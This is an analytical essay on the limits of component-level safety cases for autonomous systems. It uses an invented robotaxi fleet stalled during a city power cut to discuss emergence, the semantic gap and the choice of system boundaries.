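# Emergence and System Boundaries as Limits on Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems

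## Component-level safety arguments and the features of complex systems

A safety case is a structured, reviewable argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. An autonomous system is a machine or software agent that chooses its actions without moment-to-moment human control, and engineers usually build its safety case from claims about its parts. Complexity science, which studies systems whose behaviour comes from interactions among their parts, gives reasons to doubt that such claims are always enough to show that the whole system is safe.

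A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 illustrates this doubt. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, treating them as four-way stops. But the fleet also sent so many requests for human confirmation at once that replies were delayed, and stalled robotaxis blocked traffic lanes. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) reported after a public hearing that they also got in the way of emergency crews.

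### From hazards to parts and back again

A conventional safety argument begins with the hazards of the whole system, which engineers often list using a standard set of prompts. *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual three: a function is missing when the system needs it, present when it should not be, or wrong in value. For a car's brakes, these would be no braking before an obstacle, hard braking on an empty road, and braking that is too weak. Engineers assign each hazard a severity and a tolerable frequency. In civil aviation, for example, a catastrophic event may occur no more than once in a billion flying hours.

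Next, the engineers turn each hazard into requirements on parts. The camera must detect an obstacle at a certain distance, the computer must decide within a certain time, and the brakes must deliver a certain force. Testers check each part against its own requirement. Finally, the engineers combine the results using a model of how the parts connect. In a fault tree, a diagram of the faults that could lead to one hazard, small probabilities roughly add where any single fault is enough to cause the harm. They multiply where several faults must coincide, provided the faults are independent.

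Component-level safety arguments worked for the systems they were developed for. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that the danger in older electronic systems came mostly from random hardware failures and design faults such as software bugs, so an engineer could trace the effects of one faulty part at a time through a model of the rest of the system.

This form of argument now also has legal weight. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which require manufacturers to demonstrate that a driving system poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a safety-case approach as central to those rules. According to the summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs'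 *ADS* (2026), the safety case must show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. Because a single vehicle performs that task, a manufacturer could apparently meet this requirement without making any claim about how its vehicles behave collectively, although the duty to monitor vehicles after deployment might later reveal fleet-wide problems.

### A small safety case

Here is an invented example, much simpler than any real one and not Waymo's. Its top claim is that a service of 1,000 robotaxis is acceptably safe in its city, including when traffic lights lose power. Three sub-claims support it.

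| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Each vehicle recognises a dark traffic light and crosses as if at a four-way stop | Simulation, track tests, records of crossings during small outages | Other drivers behave as they did in the tests |
| A vehicle that is unsure sends a request to a remote assistant, who responds within a minute 99% of the time | Six months of response times | Requests arrive at about the usual rate |
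| A vehicle that gets no response stops without hitting anything and stays put | Tests with the radio link cut | Stopped vehicles are rare enough for traffic to flow round them |

The inference step is that if all three sub-claims hold, so does the top claim that the service is acceptably safe. Complexity threatens this step. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, call such a step an "asserted inference" and distinguish doubts about it from doubts about the evidence or the stated context. The distinction matters because better evidence doesn't repair a bad inference. Ten times as many track tests would make the sub-claim about crossings more certain, but would not make the inference to the top claim any more certain.

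An example with invented figures shows how the step can fail. Suppose that each vehicle in a fleet of 1,000 sends one request in ten hours of driving, so the fleet sends about 100 an hour. Five assistants who need a minute per request can clear 300 an hour, so they are idle two-thirds of the time and the response records look excellent. Then the power fails across the city, and each vehicle meets enough dark lights to send a request every ten minutes of driving. If all 1,000 kept moving, they would send 6,000 requests an hour. But each vehicle stops while it waits for a response, so within an hour or so the fleet settles at the point where new requests match the 300 responses an hour. About 50 vehicles are then driving and 950 are standing in the road, each for a little over three hours at a time.

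No part has broken. Every crossing is correct, and every stopped vehicle has stopped without hitting anything. The case openly stated an assumption about the rate of requests that proved false, and a competent reviewer would have asked about a city-wide outage. But the inference also needs a premise that the table doesn't contain, that these sub-claims and assumptions cover every way the service could do serious harm. An engineer who has thought of the backlog can add a sub-claim about it. It is harder to know when the list is complete, and testing the parts can't show that.

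### The York account of complexity

The idea that safety is a property of the whole system predates robotaxis. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that when parts interact in ways operators cannot follow, and one event triggers the next too quickly for anyone to intervene, small failures will occasionally combine into a disaster, however carefully people look after each part. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as an emergent property of the whole system and accidents as failures to control how its parts interact. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) argue that fault-based analysis is no longer enough and turn to Leveson's methods, including the hazard analysis STPA.

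Their own vocabulary comes from a University of York study. In July 2019, Engineering X, an initiative of the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation, convened 40 experts, who confirmed the organisers' view that older safety tools no longer suited current problems. That December, Engineering X commissioned John McDermid, Simon Burton, Philip Garnett and Rob Weaver to work out what a safe complex system is. They drew on accidents in aviation, health care, road transport and supply networks, and in 2021 they applied the result to automated driving.

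McDermid and colleagues call their conceptual study preliminary. They used the accident cases to develop their categories, so those cases can't also serve as an independent test of the categories. The study's finding that some industries have become remarkably safe over the decades under conventional safety management also counts against its argument. McDermid and colleagues answer that systems are now growing more complex and interconnected than existing methods can handle. This forecast is plausible, but a set of definitions cannot establish it.

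### Four features

*Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) defines a complex system as one with some emergent behaviours, which arise from interactions between the parts and which nobody would predict from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. It also describes three features that most complex systems share: semi-permeable boundaries, self-organisation, and non-linearity, which includes mode transitions and tipping points.

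Traffic on a side street can be an everyday case of emergence. If a navigation app sends many drivers down the street because it is each driver's quickest route, it can become slower than the main road it was supposed to bypass. Nobody chose that outcome, and inspecting any one car or any one driver's directions would reveal nothing wrong. A system's size has little to do with whether it is complex. McDermid and colleagues cite the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, as a tiny system that counts as complex, and they think small systems with machine learning probably count too, especially those that go on learning in use. The Game of Life is a slightly awkward example, since anyone can run it on a laptop and see what happens. A few lines of arithmetic were likewise enough to predict the backlog in the invented fleet, once someone had thought to ask,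 so the definition is evidently stricter than some of the examples people bring under it.

A semi-permeable boundary shifts with the purpose of the analysis, and influences cross it in both directions. Engineers checking how well an automated car drives can draw the boundary around its sensors, computer and actuators. For a taxi service, Burton and colleagues would also include other traffic, the emergency services and the road infrastructure. Influences cross the boundary when, for example, an automated car brakes early for a cyclist and the impatient driver behind swings out to overtake. The car's sensors then register a hazard that its own braking helped to create. In the small safety case above, all three sub-claims concern things that the operator owns or employs, so a fire engine stuck behind a stopped robotaxi lies outside the boundary. Other robotaxis can end up outside it too. In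 *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the vehicles in San Francisco were blocking each other. Clearing them might have meant moving particular ones first, which is hard for an operator that treats each vehicle as independent.

In a non-linear system, the same change can have a proportionate effect, no effect or an enormous one, depending on the system's state. A familiar example is the jam that forms on a busy motorway without an accident or roadworks. One driver tapping the brakes has no lasting effect in light traffic but can stop a whole line of cars in heavy traffic. The invented fleet has a mild form of this. Its request rate can triple, from one every ten hours of driving to one every three hours and twenty minutes, with hardly any effect before the assistants run out of capacity. If the rate then doubles, half the fleet is at a standstill.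 A tipping point is a sharper form, in which a small further change at a threshold moves the system into a different state. McDermid and colleagues note that researchers have found early warning signs of such thresholds in some systems, though what follows is much harder to predict. They also point out that a tipping point can be welcome, as when an organisation reorganises itself in a crisis. Thresholds make extrapolation a problem for a safety case, because even a large amount of evidence from one side may reveal very little about the other.

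Self-organisation is order that arises without central control. When an ambulance comes up behind a queue at a junction, drivers edge left and right, some creep over the stop line, and a lane opens that nobody designed or directed. Burton and colleagues also count this as an ad hoc system, which forms for half a minute and dissolves. They say the same of the slower process in which people change how they drive and walk around automated vehicles. Rueß and Burton add heavy traffic that mixes human drivers with automated vehicles from several manufacturers, each following its own norms of behaviour. Each manufacturer can write a safety case for its own product but has little or no control over the mixed traffic, and it is not clear who would write the safety case for that traffic.

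### Failures without a faulty part

These features give rise to systemic failure, which Burton and McDermid define as system-level failure caused by interactions among the behaviours of the system's components, or by the system's interactions with its environment or dependence on it. Faulty parts and software bugs may contribute, but they are not sufficient causes, as Burton and colleagues wrote in their earlier paper.

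McDermid and colleagues use aircraft to illustrate the difference between component and systemic failures. If bad manufacturing makes a brake seize, and a tyre bursts on landing because the wheel cannot turn, that is a component failure. They regard the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as systemic, since the unsafe behaviour belonged to the aircraft and its pilots together. However, false readings from a single sensor set off the automatic nose-down commands in both crashes, and a more traditional engineer might well call dependence on one sensor an ordinary design fault that an ordinary fault analysis should have caught. McDermid and colleagues would presumably reply that the false reading did not bring the aircraft down by itself, because the crews also had to work out, in very little time, what the aircraft was doing. They think a simulation that included pilots might have exposed the danger, so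 a systemic failure, in their sense, is hard to find by inspecting parts but need not be hard to find by other means.

The three standard prompts work because a component can fail in only a limited number of ways. As of 2021, McDermid and colleagues knew of no comparable checklist that analysts could use for systemic failures.

Safety standards have also changed. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun blinding a camera that works as designed. It has engineers search for the conditions that trigger such hazards, then argue that the risk from conditions they haven't found is acceptably low. Burton and McDermid regard this as an extension of the older approach, but object that the standard gives no guidance on how to set a numerical limit for that remaining risk and that it considers only technical shortcomings. SCSWG's *Guidance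 on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems* (2026), from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club in Britain, goes further. It states without qualification that traditional techniques cannot adequately analyse the complex systems now in use, partly because those systems show emergent behaviour. However, it then describes tools that can either replace or augment the traditional ones, which leaves more room for the old methods than its opening statement suggests.

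### The semantic gap

A system can also meet its specification exactly and still not do what anybody wanted. Burton and his co-authors call the difference between intended and specified behaviour the semantic gap, a term they take from Bergenhem and colleagues. The gap arises when people's intentions, which are partly unspoken and often ambiguous, cover more than the explicit specification.

The specification "treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop" captures only part of the intention behind it, which is something like "get through the junction as a sensible driver would". A sensible driver also makes room for a fire engine and does not sit in the middle of a junction waiting for advice. Burton and colleagues found a similar gap on Britain's smart motorways, where a red X above a lane means that vehicles must move out of it. The regulations they examined for automated lane keeping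 systems did not cover the sign or require a car to be able to change lanes, so a car could comply with them and still continue down a closed lane.

Burton and Herd trace the gap to three causes. First, the environment is too complicated and unpredictable for anyone to specify the right behaviour in every situation. Second, the system and its interactions with other machines and people are complicated. Third, decisions are passing from humans to machines that lack a human's understanding of what is being decided. Rules for human drivers can be short because drivers close much of the gap without noticing. When a machine replaces the driver, someone has to write down what the driver used to supply.

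The small safety case therefore has a problem in its top-level claim as well as in the inference from its sub-claims. Even if that inference were sound, the phrase "acceptably safe" might cover collisions but not delayed ambulances.

### From a complex street to a doubtful argument

Burton and Herd describe how complexity in the world leads to doubt about a safety argument. One example is a vehicle approaching a traffic light that has lost power at night. People on the street react to one another, and no model of the street is complete. The vehicle observes it through noisy sensors with limited range and resolution; Rueß and Burton mention lens flare in cameras and false radar echoes from manhole covers. The unpowered traffic light is particularly hard to observe because the evidence for it is the absence of a light, and a lit signal behind a parked lorry looks much the same.

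Software then interprets the observations. Much of it is built with machine learning, which engineers choose because the inputs are messy and incomplete. Rueß and Burton note that machine learning adds uncertainty of its own. The vehicle acts on the result and other road users react, so what it observes a second later depends partly on its own actions.

Like the vehicle, which senses only part of the street, the engineer who writes the safety case has a partial view, because tests, simulations and driving records show only some of the vehicle's behavior. This leaves assurance uncertainty, which Burton and Herd define as a lack of knowledge, and thus of confidence, about whether an assurance argument is complete and valid. The uncertainty can lie in the evidence, as when six months of response times include no large outage. It can also lie in the reasoning, here the step from three sub-claims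 to a safe service, or in the top claim, if "acceptably safe" leaves out something the public cares about. It can grow with time, since an argument that was sound for 100 vehicles may not be sound for 1,000, even if the code stays the same. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) start from the causes of this uncertainty and look for extensions to conventional assurance that might reduce it, aiming to match the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems.

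Outside that group of authors, *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) restates assurance uncertainty as residual risk, the risk that remains after engineers have done what they can. This usefully ties the idea to a quantity regulators already work with, but it blurs the difference between the two concepts. Residual risk concerns harm to people, while assurance uncertainty, as Burton and Herd define it, concerns what an argument entitles anyone to conclude. A fleet with a poor safety case may still be safe, and a tidy safety case does not guarantee safety, since the 1,000 hypothetical robotaxis had one until the evening the lights went out.

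## What it means for behaviour to be unpredictable from the parts

Under the York definition, a complex system has behaviours that "would not be predicted" from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. The definition does not specify who is predicting or with what tools. The phrase could mean that a particular team did not predict the behaviour, or that nobody could have done so without running a simulation. It could also mean that no general method can compute the behaviour from a complete description of the parts, or even that the parts alone do not determine it. Axelsson (2022) surveyed the literature for systems engineers and found no precise, generally accepted account of emergence.

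Some engineers use the word more loosely still. *Systems Assurance, Complexity and Emergence* (Hessami and Karcanias, 2010) counts cost, reliability and perceived value as emergent properties, alongside safety. *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, by the philosopher Mark Bedau, calls this nominal emergence, in which the whole has a kind of property that its parts cannot have. For example, a circle has a shape, which none of its points has. But the shape can be deduced from the fact that all the points lie at the same distance from a centre, so a nominally emergent property may be entirely predictable. The claim that safety is an emergent property is sometimes true only in this sense, and then it gives no reason to think that safety is hard to predict.

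### A surprise to the people involved

Johnson (2005), in *2nd Workshop on Complexity in Design and Engineering*, retells Galileo's story of masons who stored a marble column on a support at each end. They worried that it would break under its own weight, so they added a third support in the middle, and the column broke exactly there. One of the end supports had decayed while the middle one stayed hard, which left half the column hanging unsupported.

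The masons did not predict this, but they could have seen it from a sketch. This kind of surprise depends on what the observer knows. Johnson notes that knowledge of a large system is usually spread over many people, so a behaviour that astonishes one group may be obvious to colleagues with more data. A safety engineer can address this with ordinary measures, by bringing in a reviewer from another department, asking more what-if questions, and keeping better records of what the operators already know.

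### Nothing shorter than a simulation

Bedau's own concept is weak emergence. A property of a whole is weakly emergent if it follows from the complete facts about the parts but can be derived from them only by simulation. Those facts include the rules each part follows, the starting state, whatever enters from outside and any chance events. Simulation means updating every part, step by step, until the answer appears, rather than using a shortcut such as a formula. The definition does not depend on whether anyone is surprised. Simple arithmetic was enough to predict the backlog in the invented robotaxi fleet, so that backlog was not weakly emergent.

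Bedau explains the difference with variants of the Game of Life. In a variant he calls Spreading Life, a dead cell comes alive if it has a live neighbour, and live cells never die. A single live cell grows into a square that gains one cell on every side at each step, so we can work out without running it that the sides will be 2,000,001 cells long after a million steps. In the Game of Life itself, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Under these rules, a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino spreads and throws off debris. Bedau says that the only way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to let it run. It settles down after 1,103 steps.

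A faster computer would not change this, because it would go through the same steps. If a short cut exists, the property is not weakly emergent, even if nobody has found the short cut. This makes the label hard to apply, because an engineer who hasn't found a short cut usually cannot show that none exists. But she has to simulate either way, and Bedau allows for degrees of weak emergence, including properties that people could derive in principle but must simulate in practice.

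Other writers define weak emergence differently. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles at the lower level, which makes emergence depend partly on the observer. One of his examples is a computer that overloads when about 35 people are using it, although the number 35 need not appear anywhere in its design. The Engineering Professors' Council's *Understanding emergence in complex engineering systems* describes weakly emergent behaviour as predictable in theory but impossible to compute in practice, and classes most emergence in engineering as weak. Bedau's definition is the most useful for a safety case because it indicates what evidence would show whether a behaviour is weakly emergent.

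It also leaves room for useful generalisations. Bedau finds that if live cells need exactly three live neighbours to survive, instead of two or three, every starting pattern soon collapses into a few static or blinking remnants. If two live neighbours are required for both birth and survival, a chaotic mixture spreads across the board from almost any start. Only a simulation gives the exact pattern, but a safety engineer seldom needs that. She needs to know that the number of stopped vehicles stays below some limit, and she might be able to infer that from a reliable regularity. But people learn these regularities by watching many runs. A software update to a fleet changes the rules, and even a small change can replace one regularity with its opposite.

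### No general method at all

Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, prove something stronger about Ising lattices, which physicists first used as models of magnets. An Ising lattice is a grid of sites, called spins, each in state 0 or 1 and each interacting only with its immediate neighbours. Every arrangement of the spins has an energy:

H = Σ c(x,y) · s(x) · s(y) + Σ M(x) · s(x)

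Here s(x) is the state of the spin at site x, c(x,y) is the strength of the interaction between neighbours x and y, and M(x) is the external magnetic field at x. The ground state is the arrangement of spins with the lowest energy. In a periodic lattice the same block of interactions repeats, so a short list of numbers describes all the interactions in an infinite lattice. Could someone who knows those numbers and the field applied along one edge calculate a large-scale property such as the magnetisation, the share of spins in state 1?

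The proof that no general method can do this works by building a computer into the magnet. Alan Turing showed that no single procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial question about which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Gu and colleagues design small blocks of spins whose lowest-energy arrangement carries out a logical operation. They tile these blocks so that successive layers of the lattice hold successive steps of a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life that can run any program. The magnetic field along the edge supplies the input, and the ground state records the entire run.

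The share of live cells, averaged over all time, depends on what the program does, so no general method can compute it. Finally, Gu and colleagues insert large "magnifier" blocks, which settle into all 0s or all 1s according to the cell they copy. These blocks dominate the lattice, so its magnetisation follows the share of live cells. A method that computed the magnetisation of every such lattice would therefore answer questions that, by Rice's theorem, no general method can answer. Gu and colleagues extend the argument to other large-scale quantities, including correlations between spins some distance apart.

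The result rules out a method that works for every lattice, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that many particular lattices are solvable. Similarly, Rice's theorem applies to programs in general, but engineers still prove things about particular programs, partly by writing them in ways that make proof easier.

The result also concerns infinite lattices. Gu and colleagues accept that most scientists regard any finite system as computable, but answer that physicists understand real materials through concepts such as phase transitions, which strictly apply only to infinite systems. This is a fair defence of the theorem's importance to physics, but it does little to undermine a safety case, since a city has a finite number of vehicles and a safety claim covers a finite period. For finite systems, the remaining difficulty is the amount of computation required. A grid of only 300 spins has 2³⁰⁰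 possible arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so checking them one by one is infeasible, though better methods often make this unnecessary.

*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* challenges a different assumption, that prediction has to be infinitely precise, by examining whether a coarser model of an undecidable system might be predictable. Safety engineers often want only a coarse answer, such as whether more than 50 vehicles are stuck, rather than which ones. But a coarse quantity can still be unpredictable, as magnetisation is, even though it is an average over the whole lattice.

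### Not fixed by the parts alone

Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. C. D. Broad had already written in 1925 that nobody could deduce such a property from complete knowledge of the parts "in isolation or in other wholes" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*). Broad still thought that the lower level completely determined the property. Chalmers agrees that the lower-level facts determine what happens, but only together with additional laws of nature that connect the two levels.

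Chalmers's one clear example of strong emergence is consciousness. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. If a fleet of vehicles had a strongly emergent behaviour, a simulation built from the vehicles' own rules would not reproduce it however long it ran, and engineers could discover it only by observing the whole fleet. Nothing suggests that they need to worry about this, and Bedau finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any part in contemporary science.

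The border between weak and strong emergence is still in dispute. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) explores the hypothesis that the population density towards which the Game of Life settles is strongly emergent. This is hard to accept by Chalmers's definition, since the rules and the starting pattern fix every cell, and anyone can count the live cells at a given step. Gu and colleagues treat a very similar quantity, the long-run share of live cells on an infinite board, as uncomputable by any general method. A quantity can be uncomputable even though the parts fix its value, and this is easy to mistake for strong emergence.

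### Do traffic jams qualify?

Taken literally, the words "and their interactions alone" make the York definition much stronger than most engineering examples need. Someone who knows all the parts and their interactions can simulate the system, given its starting state and outside events. If the simulation reproduces a behaviour, the behaviour follows from that knowledge. The definition would then cover only uncomputable or strongly emergent behaviour, and there is no known example of either in a fleet of vehicles. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* uses even stronger wording, under which it is "not possible" to predict the behaviour.

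Yet Burton and colleagues illustrate how complex systems behave with spontaneous traffic jams, which simple models can reproduce. In *Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby says the one extra rule a model needs is that faster cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake slower ones and have to brake. More sophisticated models predict phantom jams, which travel along a road as waves. Rushby concludes that a quality is emergent only until someone learns to explain it. Traffic jams therefore fail the York test on the literal reading.

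Traffic jams fit weak emergence better, and Bedau lists them as plausible candidates, but whether they qualify depends on what is being predicted. He imagines a transit strike that pushes traffic above a critical density, making everyone late for work. They would still have been late if different cars had been on the road. If someone can derive the critical density from the way people drive, there is a short cut to predicting whether a jam will form, though there may be none to predicting which car stops at 8.14.

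One way to keep the York definition is to read "would not be predicted" as referring to what competent engineers predict in practice. Jams then meet the definition, or once did, but whether a system is complex depends on which engineers are asked and when. A better option is to leave interactions out of the definition and ask only what someone would predict from separate knowledge of each part, which is close to Broad's "in isolation or in other wholes". Jams and the backlog of robotaxis both meet this version. It is also enough to support the case against component-level safety arguments, because the evidence in those arguments comes largely from parts tested separately. However, it makes a great many ordinary systems count as complex.

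### Is "emergent" a name for ignorance?

Sceptics say that "emergent" usually means "not analysed". Johnson traces the objection to the philosopher Stephen Pepper, who argued in 1926 that novel patterns reveal gaps in our theories rather than anything special about the world. On this view, we should add laws that cover the new conditions. Johnson replies that this would take dozens of unconnected laws, each for a narrow set of circumstances. His reply shows that Pepper's approach is inelegant more than it shows that it is wrong, and safety engineers already work with long lists of special cases. Rushby also leans towards the sceptical view, answering "Probably the latter" when asked whether misbehaviour in complex systems is emergent or just unexpected.

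Johnson points out that after an accident, it is easy to call any behaviour emergent simply because the designers had not predicted it. Philosophers usually call behaviour emergent only if a person with thorough knowledge of the system and its surroundings could not have predicted it. Engineers have often warned of accidents that later happened, so those accidents were not emergent by that standard, and calling them emergent mainly helps whoever ignored the warnings.

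The objection is right about many uses of the word, but some behaviours are properties of a combination, however well people understand them. Tom Maibaum made this point in comments that Johnson printed with the paper, using the standard puzzle in which philosophers sit round a table and share forks. The specification requires only that a hungry philosopher eventually picks up the forks and eats. Once everyone at the table has to eat, each philosopher must also eventually put the forks down, which nobody had specified. Maibaum calls the source of such properties underspecification, meaning that the description of each component leaves something open and the combination determines it. In the small safety case for robotaxis, a vehicle that gets no response "stops without hitting anything and stays put". The safety case doesn't limit how long it stays, which is about a minute on a normal day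 and over three hours in the power cut.

In a classification used for systems built from other, independently run systems, a behaviour is emergent if explaining it takes concepts that do not apply to the parts on their own, whether or not it surprises anyone. The classification then sorts emergent behaviours by whether engineers expect them and whether they are beneficial or detrimental. Expected benefits are the reason for building the system, and unexpected benefits are good luck. Design rules can prevent expected harms, so the remaining safety problem is unexpected harms. Deadlock, in which two programs each wait forever for something the other holds, was once mysterious and unexpected, but students now learn how to avoid it. It is still emergent because it is a property of the two programs together.

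Ignorance of emergent behaviour also weakens a safety case, whether or not the behaviour could be predicted in principle. The IET, a British engineering institution, tells managers and engineers that without an understanding of a system's emergent properties "confidence in its safety cannot be claimed". That is a little too strong, as confidence comes in degrees, but the reasoning is sound. A reviewer who learns that nobody has examined how the vehicles affect one another has less reason to trust the safety case, even if a week's work would fill the gap. The sceptic can accept all of this, since it shows that the safety argument is unfinished but doesn't show that nobody could finish it.

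### Cost and coverage

The undecidability result would set a limit in principle, but only for idealised infinite systems. For real fleets, engineers have reason to expect nothing worse than weak emergence, where the limits are how much computation simulation requires and how many cases it covers. Each run shows what happens from one starting state under one sequence of outside events. In the Game of Life, changing a single cell at the start can change everything that follows, so one run may be a poor guide to what happens in similar cases.

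Suppose ten conditions matter to a robotaxi service, such as the size of a power cut, the weather and the number of remote assistants on duty, and each has five possible settings. That makes about 9.8 million combinations. At a minute per run, 1,000 computers could simulate them all in a week. Adding an eleventh condition would increase this to five weeks, and each combination would need many runs to account for chance events. More money and better choices about which combinations to run can greatly increase the number of conditions that can be covered.

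Money helps less with a condition that nobody listed or an interaction that nobody modelled. Rushby's traffic example shows how much can depend on one rule. If the model omits the fact that fast cars get stuck behind slow ones, the simulated road may stay clear through all 9.8 million runs.

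## How the choice of system boundary decides what a safety argument covers

A model can omit an interaction because nobody thought of it or because an engineer drew a system boundary that excluded it. The system of interest is whatever the engineer puts inside that boundary, and everything else is its environment. Every safety case needs a boundary, since nobody can analyse a car together with everything around it. But engineers usually assume facts about the environment, whereas they need evidence for claims about the system.

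### When a boundary is harmless

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives conditions under which people can safely study the parts of a system separately. His example is a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly and whose walls between rooms insulate well, with thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will be almost equally warm after a few hours, but the rooms may still differ a good deal. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature.

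Simon describes the building with a table of coefficients r(i,j), the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j per degree of temperature difference. The coefficient is large for neighbours in the same room, at most a small number ε for neighbours on opposite sides of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. He calls a system with this pattern nearly decomposable. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, a room depends on the others only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough.

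Suppose that four cubicles stand in a row, two in each of two rooms. For each degree of difference between neighboring cubicles, heat flow changes each one's temperature by 1 degree an hour if a partition separates them, and by 0.01 degrees an hour if the room wall does. Differences within a room then halve about every 21 minutes, and the difference between the rooms halves about every 69 hours. Someone predicting whether one room will overheat can therefore ignore the other room if the prediction is for this afternoon, but not if it is for next week. Whether a boundary is harmless depends on the claim, especially the period it covers.

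On a normal day, the invented fleet of 1,000 robotaxis is nearly decomposable too. If requests arrive at random, fewer than one in twenty arrive when all five assistants are busy, so one vehicle's wait hardly depends on the others. In the power cut, nearly every request joins a queue, so each vehicle's wait depends much more on how many others have stopped, even though nobody has changed any part of the system.

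Simon's building cannot do this, because its coefficients stay fixed. *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises the general objection that non-linearity, which the 1962 paper leaves out, makes it hard to separate the influences of connected subsystems. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, calls its assumption "a little optimistic" for much the same reason. Simon conceded that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable ones, but thought them common in nature. His point about aggregates is still useful for the fleet. Except when vehicles physically block one another, they interact mainly through the length of the queue, so if an engineer wants to monitor a single number, it should be the queue length.

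### Who draws the line

Cilliers argues in *Why We Cannot Know Complex Things Completely* that boundaries are often constructions that people impose to reduce complexity. The parts of a complex system are so richly connected that each has a short route to the outside. He describes the boundary as "folded in", which leaves an observer unsure whether a given part is inside or outside. The remote assistant, for example, sits in an office miles from the robotaxi, but her answer determines when it moves.

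Richardson and Lissack, in *On the status of boundaries, both natural and organizational*, think that boundaries differ in how long they last, from those of protons, which may outlast the present age of the universe, to those of eddies in a turbulent fluid. They reject both the view that boundaries simply exist and the view that people merely invent them. Which boundaries an observer picks out depends on the scale and purpose of the inquiry. Richardson and Lissack draw a curve of this range of stability but admit that it has no theoretical or empirical basis, so their argument is conceptual. Engineers can apply it by asking how long a given boundary will last. The casing round a car's computer lasts as long as the car, but a group of vehicles stuck at the same junction may exist for an hour and has no parts list.

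An observer chooses the system boundary, but some boundaries are wrong for a given claim. For example, an analysis that leaves out ambulances cannot support a claim that ambulances will get through.

### What happens to the things outside

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a University of York method for making a safety case for one machine-learning component. Its six stages set the scope, derive the component's requirements, and assure the component's data, training, verification and deployment in the larger system. The safety case opens with the claim that the component meets the safety requirements allocated to it. AMLAS explicitly assumes that the wider safety process has identified those requirements correctly.

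One requirement in Paterson and colleagues' worked example is that a camera-based stop-sign detector report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. If the camera takes 25 frames a second, a detector at that limit reports a phantom sign every four seconds on average, so the car is safe only if some other component discards isolated detections. If errors in successive frames were independent, requiring three detections in a row would reduce the false alarms to about one every eleven hours. But an advertising board that looks like a stop sign in one frame will probably look like one in the next. Paterson and colleagues say clearly that such requirements depend on an analysis of the rest of the vehicle. Still, an engineer could collect all the evidence that the detector meets the 1% limit without learning whether the other component discards repeated false detections of an advertising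 board.

The risk is that nobody tests what lies outside the boundary. Testers usually plan their tests from the claims in a safety case and treat its assumptions as background. Richardson and Lissack say that boundary assumptions go unquestioned "all too often". In *Beyond the boundaries*, Judge and Elahi collect failures that they attribute to perceived boundaries and sort them into three types. In a myopic system, people overlook the surroundings; in an accidental one, new connections build up over time; and in a disjointed one, information fails to pass between parts. They stress that somebody often had the missing knowledge, but that it never reached the decision-makers. They chose their cases to illustrate the types, and neither work counts how often safety cases contain untested assumptions.

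One of their examples shows that an assumption can be quite easy to test. British and Irish lighthouse authorities, working with the UK Ministry of Defence, ran a trial at sea to find out what happens when satellite positioning fails. Many systems on board turned out to depend on it, and their simultaneous alarms overwhelmed the crews.

### One stopped robotaxi at three boundaries

Suppose a robotaxi from the hypothetical fleet stops at a dark junction, gets no reply from the remote assistants and stays there for three hours. Whether this counts as a hazard depends on where the engineer drew the system boundary.

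| Boundary | What counts as a hazard | Who owns it | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's electronics | The vehicle drives into cross traffic, brakes for nothing or fails to stop | The manufacturer and its suppliers | Sensor tests, tests with deliberately introduced faults, track tests with the radio link cut |
| The vehicle with its remote staff | An assistant gives wrong advice, or gives it so late that the vehicle blocks a lane | The operator | Response times, staffing records, drills with hundreds of simultaneous requests |
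| The mobility service within the city | Stopped vehicles delay an ambulance, trap a bus or block one another | The operator, the city, the emergency services and the electricity company, each for a share | Emergency dispatch records, traffic simulations, joint exercises, maps of which junctions share a power supply |

For an engineer working on the electronics, the three-hour stop is a success because the vehicle lost contact and came to rest without hitting anything, but for the city it is a hazard. Making the vehicles stop more readily might strengthen the argument about collisions and weaken the argument about ambulances. Evidence for the first argument also cannot be reused for the second, because a thousand faultless stops on a test track reveal very little about how long an ambulance will take to cross the city.

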